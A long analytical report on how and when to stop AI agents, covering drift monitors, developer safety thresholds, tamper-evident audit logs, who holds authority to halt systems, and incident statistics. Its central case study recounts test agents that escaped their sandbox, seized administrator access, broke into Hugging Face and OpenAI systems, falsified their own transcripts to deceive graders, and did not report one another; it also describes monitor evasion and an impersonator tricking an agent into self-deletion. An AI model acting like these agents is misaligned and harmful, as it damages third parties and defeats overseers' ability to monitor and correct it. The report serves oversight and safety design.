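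The experiment used 357 runs of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet model on 40 simulated tasks, ten in each of four categories. The researchers fitted the chain on 285 runs and tested the monitor on the other 72. It caught 36 of the 38 violations (94.7%), on average 3.7 steps in advance, and wrongly flagged 4 of the 34 safe runs (11.8%). A language model that judged each step separately caught 52.6% of the violations and wrongly flagged 38.2% of the safe runs. Because the test was small, the monitor's 95% confidence intervals are wide, at 83–99% for detection and 5–27% for false alarms.

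These figures make the method look better than it is. All 100 runs on communication tasks ended in a violation, as did 80 of the 100 on data-handling tasks, but only 6 of the 157 on technical tasks. A rule that flagged every communication and data-handling run before the agent had done anything would have caught 180 of the 186 violations (97%) and wrongly flagged 20 of the 171 safe runs (12%). The monitor, which receives the task category as an input, does no better.

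The definition of a violation is also coarse. Dhodapkar and Pishori acknowledge that the software records that an agent sent an email after reading sensitive data, but not whether the agent removed the sensitive parts first. A language-model judge that correctly approved an email containing no sensitive data could therefore be scored as having missed a violation.

They also report that every agent will eventually commit a violation if left unsupervised. This is because their chain has no state for finishing the task, so the agent runs forever and keeps getting new chances to go wrong. They say this result applies only to agents that run indefinitely without supervision.

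A false-alarm rate of 11.8% would produce about 118,000 false alarms among the million tasks in the earlier example. An alarm with that rate could justify only a response that causes very little disruption, such as an extra check before the next email.

The underlying idea is still sound, and the company can use it without probabilities by basing the trigger on what the agent has already done rather than on its next step. For example, once the invoice agent has opened a file of bank details, the harness can hold all its outgoing email for a person to approve.

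*Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) uses the same term for a different problem. Several models refused a malicious request in words but later carried out part of it. Their refusals were usually correct, but the harness did not end the run after a refusal. It started another cycle, in which the model might begin with something that looked harmless, such as inspecting files. A harness could instead treat a refusal as a trigger. It should pause the agent for review rather than shut it down, since a model may refuse only one part of an otherwise acceptable job.

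Drift can also build up over weeks. The usual statistical tests check whether a model's outputs have changed. *Recursive Governance* (2026) describes these tests as necessary but not sufficient for agents, and proposes that operators also track the reasoning a model writes out before each action. A large, lasting change in that reasoning would call for a review but would not prove a fault, because the written reasoning may not match what goes on inside the model.

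### Thresholds for development and release

Developers also need triggers for decisions about a whole model, such as whether to continue training it or release it. Three voluntary documents set out such triggers: Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, whose terms Perez summarises.

| | Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | Google DeepMind, version 3.1 (April 2026) |
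|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Serious help with chemical or biological weapons; potential for sabotage by widely trusted AI systems; automation of research | "Critical" capability in a tracked area, such as cybersecurity | Unacceptable risk from a critical capability, after safeguards |
| Who judges | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, in some cases with the board and a governing trust | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
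| What must follow | Published risk analysis; delay only in two situations that depend on competitors | A halt to further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | No deployment |

Anthropic's promises to delay cover much less than its list of thresholds. They apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning those that could replace its entire research staff at a competitive cost or have plausibly helped to double the pace of AI progress. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it loses its lead. If all competitors with such models have strong safety measures, it will delay until its own are at least as good. A model that crosses only a weapons threshold requires safeguards but not a delay.

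Anthropic's earlier *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to deploy a model only if its abilities were well short of the thresholds or the required safeguards were in place. The 2024 version described this as a commitment "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards". Anthropic dropped this commitment when it rewrote the policy on 24 February 2026, arguing that the overall risk depends on all developers. It said that if one paused while the others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

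Anthropic is no longer required to pause, but it can still do so voluntarily. The current text says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other situations too, and the company halted some training in 2026. If every developer adopted the same rule, one careless competitor would release all the others from their promises. Anthropic also concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether the conditions for a delay apply.

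Anthropic's reasoning is strongest for harms that a competitor's model could cause just as easily, because pausing one model achieves little if a criminal can get the same help with a weapon elsewhere. The reasoning is weaker for sabotage by a model working inside Anthropic, because a pause removes that danger whatever other companies do. The policy does state openly when the company will carry on despite a worrying finding, which is better than a promise that the company would break under pressure.

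Under OpenAI's firmer-sounding rule, a halt lasts only until the company has specified safeguards that meet its own standard. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a blog commentary on version 2, praises the clearer structure but objects that the sections on safeguards don't specify a level of assurance, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". Astra tested the rule. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that it was the first model to meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Yet Perez notes that development had continued during the August restrictions, and according to Constantin, OpenAI was by then rewriting the framework.

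All three companies decide for themselves whether they have crossed their own thresholds, which Perez calls a self-judging trigger. Anthropic does require an outside review when a report on a highly capable model leaves out information that a safety researcher would need to judge the risk. The reviewers can publish their disagreement but can't order a halt.

### Models that are already running

Perez claims that none of these frameworks provides for halting a model that is already running. OpenAI's rule concerns development, and Google DeepMind makes its decision before deployment. But every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a report that covers its publicly deployed models and explains how it decided "whether to continue AI development and deployment". Such a review could lead Anthropic to withdraw a model in use, but the policy doesn't state what finding would require that or how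 quickly the company would have to act.

OpenAI's practice has gone beyond its framework since Perez wrote in October. On 18 November 2026 the company published *Managing frontier AI risk*, an account of its safeguards from training to release. 日本時事新聞 reports that these include a mechanism that stops a model's output in research work within 35 seconds of an instruction, and the automatic stop when a model in training reaches the internet. So OpenAI now has both a stated trigger and the means to halt a running model, at least in its own research. Perez is still right about the frameworks themselves, which matters because a company can change a practice it describes in a blog post without amending its framework. The 35-second mechanism applies to research, so it gives no assurance about the copies that customers are using.

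## The records and audits on which a decision to stop rests

A company that can't audit its agent can't tell when to halt it, what the halt did, or when it is safe to restart. Suppose the clerk halts the invoice agent because of the double payment. She can show that she was right only if someone kept a record of both payments and the orders behind them. To know whether the halt worked, she has to check that none of the forty instances sent money afterward. Before the agent goes back to work, an accountant has to confirm that the repaired duplicate check catches the case it missed.

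### What the log has to contain

For every payment, the log should let the accountant work out which agent acted, on whose instructions and with whose permission. That requires at least:

- the instance that acted, the credential it used and the person or department it was acting for;
- the versions of the model and the harness, because a good record under last month's model is weak evidence about this month's;
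- the standing instructions and the text of the invoice, which may itself contain instructions that a fraudster wrote;
- every tool call, with its inputs, its result and the exact time;
- every approval, including what the approver had on the screen;
- every alert and stop command, with the times at which it arrived and took effect.

The Singapore Consensus makes "traceable identity" a separate principle. Each agent should have a unique identifier that others can verify, and narrow credentials that expire and that the agent can't pass on. A bank can then check whom it is dealing with, and investigators can attribute an action afterwards. If each of the forty instances has its own credential issued under a single parent credential, the bank can also halt one instance by cancelling its credential, or all of them by cancelling the parent. With one shared credential, it could only halt all of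 them or none.

The Consensus recommends, under the related principle of auditability, logs that reveal tampering and that reviewers can read in real time. If the accountant doesn't see the log until the next morning, it may still help her recover the money, but it will be too late to inform a decision to stop the agent that night.

### Keeping the log out of the agent's reach

The harness is the natural place to create the log because it handles every request. But an agent that gained control of the machine running the harness could also change any log kept there. The harness should therefore send each entry immediately to a separate store, run by different staff, that allows new entries but no changes to existing ones. For payments, the bank's own statement is an even better record, since nobody at the company can edit it.

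Engineers can make later changes detectable by chaining the entries. They store each entry with a hash, a short fingerprint that a program computes from the entry and the previous fingerprint:

*h*ₙ = *H*(entryₙ, *h*ₙ₋₁)

Changing an entry in the log changes its fingerprint and every later one. Someone who controls the whole log could recompute them all, so the company should send the latest fingerprint to an outsider, such as its accountant, every evening. A rewritten log would no longer match the fingerprint the outsider holds.

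The chain doesn't help if the harness wrote a false entry or left one out. To find those cases, the accountant needs a second record from another source. She could pick 100 payments at random from the bank statement and look for each one in the agent's log. If 3% of payments were missing from the log, the chance of finding all 100 would be 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%. Finding all 100 is therefore fairly good evidence that less than 3% are missing.

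### Behaviour, model, organisation and stop mechanism

An accountant who works through the payments is auditing the agent's behaviour, but she learns only what it did in the situations that arose. A tester would audit the model by giving it invoices that no supplier has sent yet, including forged ones, and might also examine its training. Someone auditing the organisation would check whether anyone read the alerts and what happened when the clerk complained. The stop mechanism needs its own audit, in which someone halts the agent during normal work and then searches the bank's records for payments made after the halt. Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* recommends such drills for groups of agents working together.

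A good result on one of these gives little assurance about the others. Knight Capital, for example, never retested its stop after moving it. OpenAI had a milder version of the problem after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. By 23 July, OpenAI's staff had reported that all work with the responsible family of models was shut down. They later found another saved version from the same family and shut it down on 29 July.

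### The intrusion into Hugging Face

The July incident is the best-documented case of an AI system that people should have stopped sooner. It began in a hacking test called ExploitGym, which ran with some safeguards off. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended, and they began looking for ways to cheat. The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's technical report of 26 August.

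| Date (2026) | What the agents did | What people knew or did |
|---|---|---|
| May | Left notes for one another on an internal server, then reached the internet | An internal team noticed some of this activity |
| 26–27 June | Gained administrator control of the server | A monitoring tool raised an alert; on-call staff traced it to the test and advised that stopping was not required |
| 4–7 July | Overloaded the server until it failed | OpenAI discovered the takeover, rebuilt the server, revoked credentials and resumed testing |
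| 8–10 July | Reached the internet again, set up a new message board and found leaked Hugging Face credentials | OpenAI did not detect it |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face's systems | Hugging Face cut off their access |
| 16–17 July | | Hugging Face announced the intrusion; OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | Broke into OpenAI's own infrastructure | A monitoring tool raised an alert |
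| 20 July | | OpenAI connected the two incidents and began containment |

Perez notes that Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from. It could do so because it controlled the machines and credentials under attack. But the agents kept working on OpenAI's computers, so a victim that can't trace an attack can protect itself and still leave the source running.

Perez says OpenAI traced the intrusion to its own agents four days later, apparently counting from the public announcement on 16 July. OpenAI made the connection seven days after Hugging Face cut the agents off on 13 July. The agents had used other people's credentials and routed some of their traffic through outside services, so identifying a credential's owner did not identify the attacker.

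OpenAI and Hugging Face found the link by comparing records. OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an outside account, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already done so, which Willison (2026) picks out as his favourite detail in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. Its investigators had also found the same outside account and the name of OpenAI's server. Meanwhile, the models had created 22 administrator accounts for themselves, which OpenAI's responders had removed. A list of authorised identities would therefore have been no use unless someone also controlled who could add to it.

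The records were good enough to justify an earlier stop. On 27 June, the on-call staff already knew that agents in the test were using the server as a message board and as a route to other machines, but the tests continued because nobody thought the evidence required a halt. When OpenAI rebuilt the server a week later, the leaders responsible for incident response did not realize that the message board existed or understand why it mattered. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have prompted a faster response. Under its new rules, responders are expected to pause the activity if they cannot conclusively identify a serious alert as false within 30 minutes.

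### What the outside investigators could learn

OpenAI invited two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, to examine the agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report their findings from six days on site, over three visits, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Their conclusions changed as they received more of the records.

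They began on 29 July with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected, and received about 200 more before they left. Each transcript contains one agent's actions and the reasoning it wrote along the way. They did not receive the full contents of the message board until late on the last day. They wrote in their first draft that they could not draw confident conclusions.

On the second visit, they tested how complete the transcripts were by taking a random sample of messages from the board and looking for the agent that had written each one. They could trace only three of 15 messages about the attack. That sample is small, but a larger check by OpenAI also put the traceable share at only about 30%. OpenAI then supplied 1,196 transcripts (some of them repeats), chosen by a simple text search for agents that had used the board. When they repeated the test on the third visit, the agents in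 the collection accounted for well over 95% of the activity on the board.

Wijk and colleagues could establish the scale of the incident because they had nearly complete records. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack. Most seemed to be trying to get information about the program that scored their test. Many wrote that the attack was outside their task but carried on. A search of all the transcripts found three to six agents that considered alerting a person, but none that did, so a company can't count on its agents to report one another.

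The investigators learned only on the third visit that agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts. In about 7% of transcripts, an agent had interfered with the recording of its commands, so the transcript did not match what had happened. The cases they found were small experiments and easy to spot. They saw no successful attempt to rewrite earlier entries, but could not rule one out. By 19 July agents had administrator access to the server that held the message board, and OpenAI did not copy its contents until the following day.

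OpenAI's account is more reassuring, saying that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately read. The two reports may refer to different logs. Neither resolves the difference, because they appeared on the same day and the investigators had not seen OpenAI's beforehand. It is safer to design a log that records commands at a point the agent can't reach even after it has taken over its own machine.

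The investigators also struggled with the volume of material. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments that models process) and had no times for individual actions, so the team had to reconstruct them. They delegated most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. Those agents missed data, invented differences between datasets and sometimes described malicious conduct too charitably. Wijk and colleagues did not catch the model lying, but were not confident that they would have noticed. Three people could not have read the material in six days without such help, though a different developer's model would at least not have been involved in the events under review.

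### What each level of access allows

| An auditor with access to | Can establish | Cannot establish |
|---|---|---|
| Public documents | What the developer claims | Whether the claims are true |
| The model, through questions and tests | How it responds to those tests | What it has done elsewhere |
| Records that the developer selected | That certain events happened | How common they were |
| Nearly complete records, and staff to question | What happened, in what order and on what scale | Why the model came to act that way |
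| The model's training records and the means to rerun it | Which training encouraged the behaviour, and whether a repair removes it | Whether staff will act on the next alert |
| Internal alerts, messages and decisions | Who knew what, and why nobody ordered a stop | How the next model will behave |

Wijk and colleagues worked first from selected records and later from nearly complete ones. They could not run the research model behind about 95% of the attacking agents, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. Their agreement also excluded any assessment of the safeguards or of OpenAI's own investigation. OpenAI's account is therefore the only source on the 27 June decision to let the test continue.

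OpenAI reports that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for cheating and for probing systems they were not supposed to touch, and that such behaviour rose during training runs that contributed to the research model. This explanation of the cause is plausible, but no outsider has checked it. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants independent researchers to test whether misbehaviour comes from specific training runs and whether the planned remedies would address it. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months. A decision to stop can't wait that long, so it will normally rest on records of behaviour, while the slower work on causes informs the decision to restart.

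### Tests, written reasoning and disclosure

A model may behave well only while it is being tested, as Volkswagen's cars did in emissions tests. Suppose 10% of models are dangerous and a test catches 90% of them. If a model passes, the chance that it is dangerous falls to about 1%. But if dangerous models detect the test half the time and then behave well, the test catches only 45% of them, and a model that passes still has an almost 6% chance of being dangerous. A failed test is still strong evidence for stopping, but a pass is a much weaker reason to continue.

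In July the agents tried to influence their assessors directly. They tried to falsify their transcripts, mainly because they believed the scorer would read them to check how they had reached an answer. OpenAI had not in fact included that check. Expecting an audit can evidently lead an agent to tamper with the evidence, so an auditor should protect the log before announcing what it is for.

OpenAI describes the models' written reasoning as highly explicit about their attempts to deceive the scorer. This may not last, because penalising a model for writing about forbidden acts may teach it to commit them without writing about them. OpenAI now plans wider use of training rewards that discourage misaligned behaviour. If those rewards depend on the written reasoning, it will become less reliable as evidence just as more monitors come to rely on it. A lack of incriminating reasoning is already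 hard to interpret. Wijk and colleagues found only rare and weak signs that agents wanted to hide from people, but warned that their search could have missed stronger ones. A log of actions therefore has to provide enough evidence to justify a stop without the written reasoning.

People outside the company usually have much less information. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 prominent agents using public information and correspondence with their developers. It concludes that most developers share little about safety, evaluations or effects on society. A developer that publishes no test results may still have tested its agent, but a customer deciding whether to halt the agent can't use unpublished results.

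### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed in an essay that AI companies accept embedded evaluators, outside testers who work inside a company with access to its systems. Perez reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the essay the same day, and that Sam Altman committed OpenAI to accepting embedded evaluators.

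Wiblin's *Landmark new METR report* (2026) mentions a tester who spent three weeks embedded at Anthropic before mid-May. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment of the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists a second exercise from August to October.

Outsiders have done more of this work since the September proposal. METR announced on 22 October that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring system and had found several new vulnerabilities. Such vulnerabilities matter because a monitor cannot trigger a stop if the agent evades it. METR also published reviews of two parts of Anthropic's August risk report, on 20 October and 5 November. These audits are useful, but each covers one system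 or document over a limited period. An evaluator who was present throughout could have asked on 27 June why the test was still running.

Critics question how independent such an evaluator can be. In the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI helped set the questions, controlled the data and could remove any non-public information from the report. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, called the terms "extremely restrictive". The commenter asked for the same access and editorial independence as the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, and suggested that the law require this after serious incidents.

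Evaluators' dependence on companies' goodwill is a bigger problem here than money. METR took no payment from OpenAI, although the team used roughly $400,000 of free computing credits, and METR's *Featured Research* page says that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have all supplied access and credits for its work. Wijk and colleagues admit that they worried about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some judgement calls in drafting and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions. An evaluator with a legal right of entry would not need to worry about being invited back. This is a good argument for Perez's proposal to give supervising authorities and independent evaluators enforceable access to the evidence.

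Companies do have reasons for confidentiality. The transcripts contained working attack methods, stolen credentials and details of how OpenAI trains its models. But most of these are reasons to limit what evaluators publish, rather than what they can read. In the July investigation, the investigators read the unredacted transcripts, but OpenAI allowed them only thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. Their report opens by stating that OpenAI did not remove anything important to their conclusions without the text saying so. Embedded evaluators could work under the same rule, provided they may also say publicly when a company has refused them access to a record.

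## Who may order a stop, and why available stops go unused

Evidence that a system should stop has no effect until it reaches someone with the authority and means to stop it. An embedded evaluator who had objected to OpenAI's test on 27 June could not have ended it. The table shows who might hold this authority over a system like the invoice agent. The entries are typical, and contracts or laws can change them.

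| Candidate | What it usually knows | What it can halt | What it gains if the system keeps running |
|---|---|---|---|
| User, such as the clerk | What the agent does in her own work | Her own session, or more if her employer gives her a button | Less work |
| Bystander, such as a supplier | The harm it has suffered | Usually nothing | Usually nothing |
| Deploying organisation | Its own logs and complaints | The harness, its tools and its credentials | Saved labour and uninterrupted service |
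| Developer | Test results and patterns across many customers | The model, for one customer or for all | Revenue and reputation |
| Cloud provider | Computing load and traffic, rarely their purpose | The servers it rents out | Fees |
| Regulator | What companies report or must hand over | Whatever the law lets it order others to halt | No revenue, but it avoids blame for the disruption |
| Court | What the parties put before it | The conduct of those parties | Nothing |
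| Automatic mechanism | Whatever its designers chose to measure | Whatever they connected it to | Nothing, though the people who set its threshold may gain |

The deploying organisation and the developer can halt the most, and they also gain the most from carrying on.

### Knowledge, authority and means

Suppose the invoice agent starts paying a fraudster on a Saturday. The supplier whose money has gone missing notices first but can't stop the agent. The clerk could confirm the fraud from the log, but only the finance director may halt the agent, and he doesn't know which server runs the harness. The IT department knows which server it is but has no authority over payments. The developer could refuse all requests from the company's account, but its staff can't tell these requests from any others.

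Perez regards this mismatch as the central problem of stopping agents. In one of his scenarios, an agent lets a connected oven overheat while the only person in the kitchen is a child with no account on the system. He would require such equipment to have a marked manual control that anyone present can use without a password. That works for an oven because the danger is visible and switching it off is safe, but a button that let any supplier halt all of a company's payments would be much easier to abuse.

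Authority to stop an agent can also be unclear when a company buys the software from a vendor. IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* asks whether the vendor or the customer's chief information officer may stop an agent embedded in office software. The customer knows how the agent is affecting its business, but the vendor may have the only control that works. They can settle the question in their contract, but they have to do so before an emergency.

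The person who has the authority to order a stop need not be the one who operates the control. As Perez points out, a regulator can order a company to use a control that the law requires the company to maintain. Without such a power, stopping a system depends on goodwill. Security firms, internet registries and service providers worked together against the Conficker worm, which began spreading in 2008, but one participant said that the coalition "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do".

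### What stopped harmful systems in practice

Perez used the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near harms, to find out how often anyone stops a harmful AI system. The copy from May 2026 held 1,480 incidents dating back to 2003. He set aside 80 to develop his coding rules and had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently code the other 1,400. He then excluded 187 incidents in which AI was incidental to the harm, leaving 1,213.

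In 972 of these, about 80%, nothing stopped the system. The other 241 stopped as follows:

| What stopped the system | Incidents | Share of stops |
|---|---|---|
| A private organisation's decision, such as withdrawing a product | 76 | 32% |
| An order from an agency or the executive | 58 | 24% |
| A court order | 41 | 17% |
| A cut-off by a platform or cloud provider | 34 | 14% |
| A technical cut-off inside the system | 32 | 13% |

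Microsoft itself decided to withdraw its chatbot Tay in 2016, within a day of the bot's first racist posts. In 2022, a Brazilian court ordered the São Paulo metro to halt its facial recognition. The rarest kind of stop was a cut-off inside the system, which is the closest to the popular idea of a kill switch.

The boundary between a stop and a later reaction is not always clear. When a security robot ran into a small child in a California shopping mall, the mall took its robots out of service within days. Perez does not count this as a stop, because the harm was already over. Yet he counts Uber's suspension of its self-driving tests after one of its cars killed a pedestrian.

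For the 972 incidents without a stop, the study also asked whether one had been feasible. In 340 cases (35%) a stop was available and nobody used it. In the other 632 a stop was possible but something was missing: legal authority in 506 cases and technology in 126. The coders found no case in which stopping was impossible even in principle. The missing element varied greatly with the kind of harm and the system's autonomy:

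| | Legal authority missing | Technology missing | Legal share |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Kind of harm** | | | |
| Economic | 128 | 11 | 92% |
| Societal | 129 | 14 | 90% |
| Informational | 236 | 50 | 83% |
| Physical | 13 | 51 | 20% |
| **Autonomy of the system** | | | |
| Not an agent | 467 | 71 | 87% |
| Assists a human decision | 34 | 25 | 58% |
| Agent | 5 | 30 | 14% |

In many of these cases, "legal authority missing" means that no one had the power to make an unwilling owner switch the system off. Owners can normally switch off their own systems without anyone's permission. Courts that heard challenges to COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, did not halt it, and no other body did either.

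### How far to trust the figures

Before Perez resolved their disagreements, the two models agreed on whether AI was central to the harm in 91% of incidents, on what stopped the system in 80%, and on whether a stop was feasible in only 60%. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.47, 0.46 and 0.32 respectively. Kappa tends to be low when most cases fall into one category, as they do here, but 0.32 is still weak agreement.

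Much of the disagreement was over whether a stop was "available but unused" or "possible but absent". Either answer is reasonable when an operator could have switched off its own system but had no duty to, and the models disagreed on 273 of the 972 cases. The figure of 340 unused stops is therefore uncertain. Perez also reviewed 24 incidents on which the models had agreed and changed the coding in five. Two models can evidently make the same mistake, though the error rate for the whole set is probably lower because he had picked hard cases.

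The 80% figure for incidents without a stop is sturdier. Among the 677 incidents that both models coded identically throughout, it is 82.6%.

The study does not establish that the obstacle is usually legal, because that finding depends heavily on one convention. Perez told the models to treat harm from AI-generated content on platforms, such as deepfakes, as a legal gap because the law mainly lacked a duty to take the content down. He also recorded that nobody can reliably screen such content in advance, which could equally be called a technical gap. Both models cited this convention in 249 of the 506 legal cases. If all 249 counted as technical instead, the legal share would fall from 80% to 41%. Perez tests a milder change, which affects only the 78 cases that the convention settled after the models had disagreed, and gets 68%.

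The convention matters less for agents, where technology was missing in 30 of 35 cases. But the study counts self-driving cars and patrol robots as agents, and only six of those 30 cases involved software agents, so it provides very little evidence about systems like the invoice agent.

A database of failures also can't show how often stops succeed. If a clerk halts an agent before it does any damage, nobody reports an incident. The database does include near harms, but a successful stop is less likely to be recorded than a public disaster, so the 80% is not the failure rate of stop conditions in general. Systems with more autonomy were stopped more often (18% of incidents for non-agents, 23% for systems that assist people and 32% for agents), but that finding also rests on the models' least reliable classifications.

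### Why people leave a stop unused

Riders passed a trapped man at Davis station in February 2026, although anyone could have pressed the escalator's stop button without permission or expertise. According to the press reports that Perez cites, two people pulled at the man briefly before moving on, and the first call for help came after about twenty minutes. A transit employee finally stopped the escalator. Some riders seem to have recognised an emergency without connecting it to the button.

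After his death, the transit authority ran a campaign reminding riders to use the buttons. When the same escalator trapped a woman in July, someone stopped it within about two minutes. One rescue does not prove that the campaign worked, but reminders cost little. Washington's transit authority once did not publicise its buttons because it feared pranks. It put up prominent signs only after a rider was strangled when her clothing caught in an escalator.

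Training and a clear rule don't solve the problem either. Pilots are supposed to abandon a landing if the approach is unstable, for example because the aircraft is too high or too fast. A 2017 report for the Flight Safety Foundation, which Perez cites, found that they do so in only about 3% of unstable approaches. A likely reason is that most unstable approaches still end in a safe landing, so pilots learn from experience that they can get away with continuing. A clerk who has seen a hundred harmless alerts may similarly learn to ignore them.

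People who supervise automated systems also tend to defer to them, which psychologists call automation bias. It leads to omission errors, in which a person fails to act because the system gave no alert, and commission errors, in which a person follows the system's advice despite contrary evidence. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) gives the example of London police using live facial recognition, who judged its matches to be correct three times as often as they were.

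Green examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents that call for human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, fourteen stress human discretion, and seven demand "meaningful" human input. He concluded that most research shows people can't reliably do what any of these policies ask. An official who approves every recommendation satisfies a ban on solely automated decisions. Officials who use their discretion often make matters worse, as when American judges detain defendants whom the algorithm recommended releasing. None of the seven policies that demand meaningful input defines it precisely.

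Green argues that the policies can even do harm, because they make a faulty algorithm look safe enough to adopt and shift the blame for its errors to the front-line official. But he also reports that an evaluation of a child-welfare screening tool in Pennsylvania found that staff were able to override many of the tool's errors.

His evidence concerns people who judge one decision at a time, such as whether to release a particular defendant, so it applies directly to a clerk who must approve every payment. It applies less to a finance director who sees that the agent has paid forty invoices twice, because the pattern is plain and the only question is whether to halt the agent. The evidence is therefore a reason not to rely on the clerk's approvals as the main safeguard, but it doesn't show that giving the clerk a stop button would be useless.

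Incentives can also keep her from pressing it. If a stop would prevent 20,000 euros of harm and a false stop would cost 1,000, then by the earlier calculation the company is better off stopping the agent whenever the alarm has more than about a 5% chance of being real. But the clerk considers what she herself stands to gain or lose. If a reprimand for a false stop matters as much to her as praise for a correct one, she will wait until that chance exceeds 50%. Between 5% and 50%, she will leave the agent running against the company's interest.

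### Making stops easier to use

One remedy is stop-work authority, which some industries give to every employee who considers a job unsafe. California adopted a more cautious version for refineries after the 2012 fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery. Any employee may recommend a shutdown, and the qualified operator in charge of the unit may order one. This division makes sense where an abrupt stop can itself cause a disaster, but it preserves the delay between noticing a danger and acting on it. The company with the invoice agent should let the clerk pause the agent herself, since suppliers can usually wait a day to be paid.

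Her authority to stop the agent is worth little if she is punished for using it. A promise not to punish anyone who stops the agent in good faith removes the risk of a reprimand, so her threshold for stopping it falls from 50% towards zero. She may then stop the agent too readily, which is tolerable if a pause costs 10 euros but not if a shutdown costs 1,000.

Existing law gives limited protection to people who order a stop. US law lets a worker refuse a task that he reasonably believes would kill or seriously injure him, but it doesn't let him shut down the plant. California and Connecticut forbid developers of the most advanced models from retaliating against safety staff who report a catastrophic risk. As Perez describes them, the state laws protect people who report a danger but would not be enough to protect an engineer who halted a training run on her own initiative.

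Automatic stops avoid this hesitation. Aviation has moved in this direction with warnings that pilots find hard to ignore, and some flight-control systems can take over from the crew to keep the aircraft within safe limits. But automatic stops can be set off by false alarms, and people watch less closely once they expect a machine to do it. If the invoice agent's monitor checks only for duplicates, the clerk may stop looking for forged bank details. The company can test for this by occasionally planting a forged invoice and seeing whether she pauses the agent.

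Green would replace reliance on individual overseers with what he calls institutional oversight. Before a government agency adopts an algorithm, it would have to justify the choice in writing and give evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could not use the algorithm without approval. This would keep out systems that nobody can supervise, but it would also delay useful ones. It would not help once an approved system goes wrong, so someone still needs the authority to stop it.

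### Wrongful stops

Making a stop easier to use also makes it easier to misuse. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), by Natalie Shapira and colleagues, describes how one of them posed as the owner of an agent called Ash on the chat service Discord by changing his display name to the owner's. In the channel where they had already been talking, Ash checked the account's permanent user ID and noticed the deception. But when the impostor opened a new private channel under the same name, Ash accepted him as the owner and complied with instructions to shut down, delete the files that held its memory and settings, and hand over administrator access.

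As a partial fix, *Agents of Chaos* suggests writing the owner's permanent user ID into the agent's instructions. The model would still have to compare the sender's ID with the owner's, and a sender might persuade it to skip that check. Perez argues that the check should work independently of the agent, which should not decide whether a valid command binds it. For the invoice agent, only a separate control program should accept stop commands, and it should verify the sender's login and permissions before halting the harness.

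The impostor also gained far too much from a single deception. Permission to pause an agent should not include permission to erase it or appoint a new administrator. The company can use a light check for pauses, because a prankster's pause does little damage, and a strict check for anything irreversible.

Shared control, in which two people must agree, protects against impostors and rogue employees but makes missed stops more likely. Suppose the finance director and the head of IT can each be reached within ten minutes 90% of the time, and each has a 1% chance in a given year of losing their password to a fraudster. If these chances are independent, the results are:

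| | Either may act alone | Both must agree |
|---|---|---|
| A needed stop goes through within ten minutes | 99% | 81% |
| A fraudster can use the control during the year | about 2% | 0.01% |

Either of them should therefore be able to pause the agent alone, while deleting its records or changing its administrator should require both.

Where everyone must be able to trigger a stop, penalties can deter some abuse. British railways fine passengers who pull an alarm without reasonable cause, but one operator still counted 219 malicious activations in 2018, which caused more than 4,100 minutes of delay. A software control can record who used it, which makes penalties easier to enforce than on an escalator, where the person who pressed the button may never be identified.

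Officials can misuse a stop too, for instance to punish a company that has criticised the government. If they don't explain an order, the suspicion that they have misused it is hard to dispel. The US government, for example, disclosed no specific national-security finding for the June 2026 order that led Anthropic to withdraw two models. Perez proposes that emergency orders state their reasons, name the activity to be stopped, limit the disruption to other users and set conditions for resuming. Those affected should get a prompt review, and each order should expire after a short period unless the agency shows that it is still necessary.

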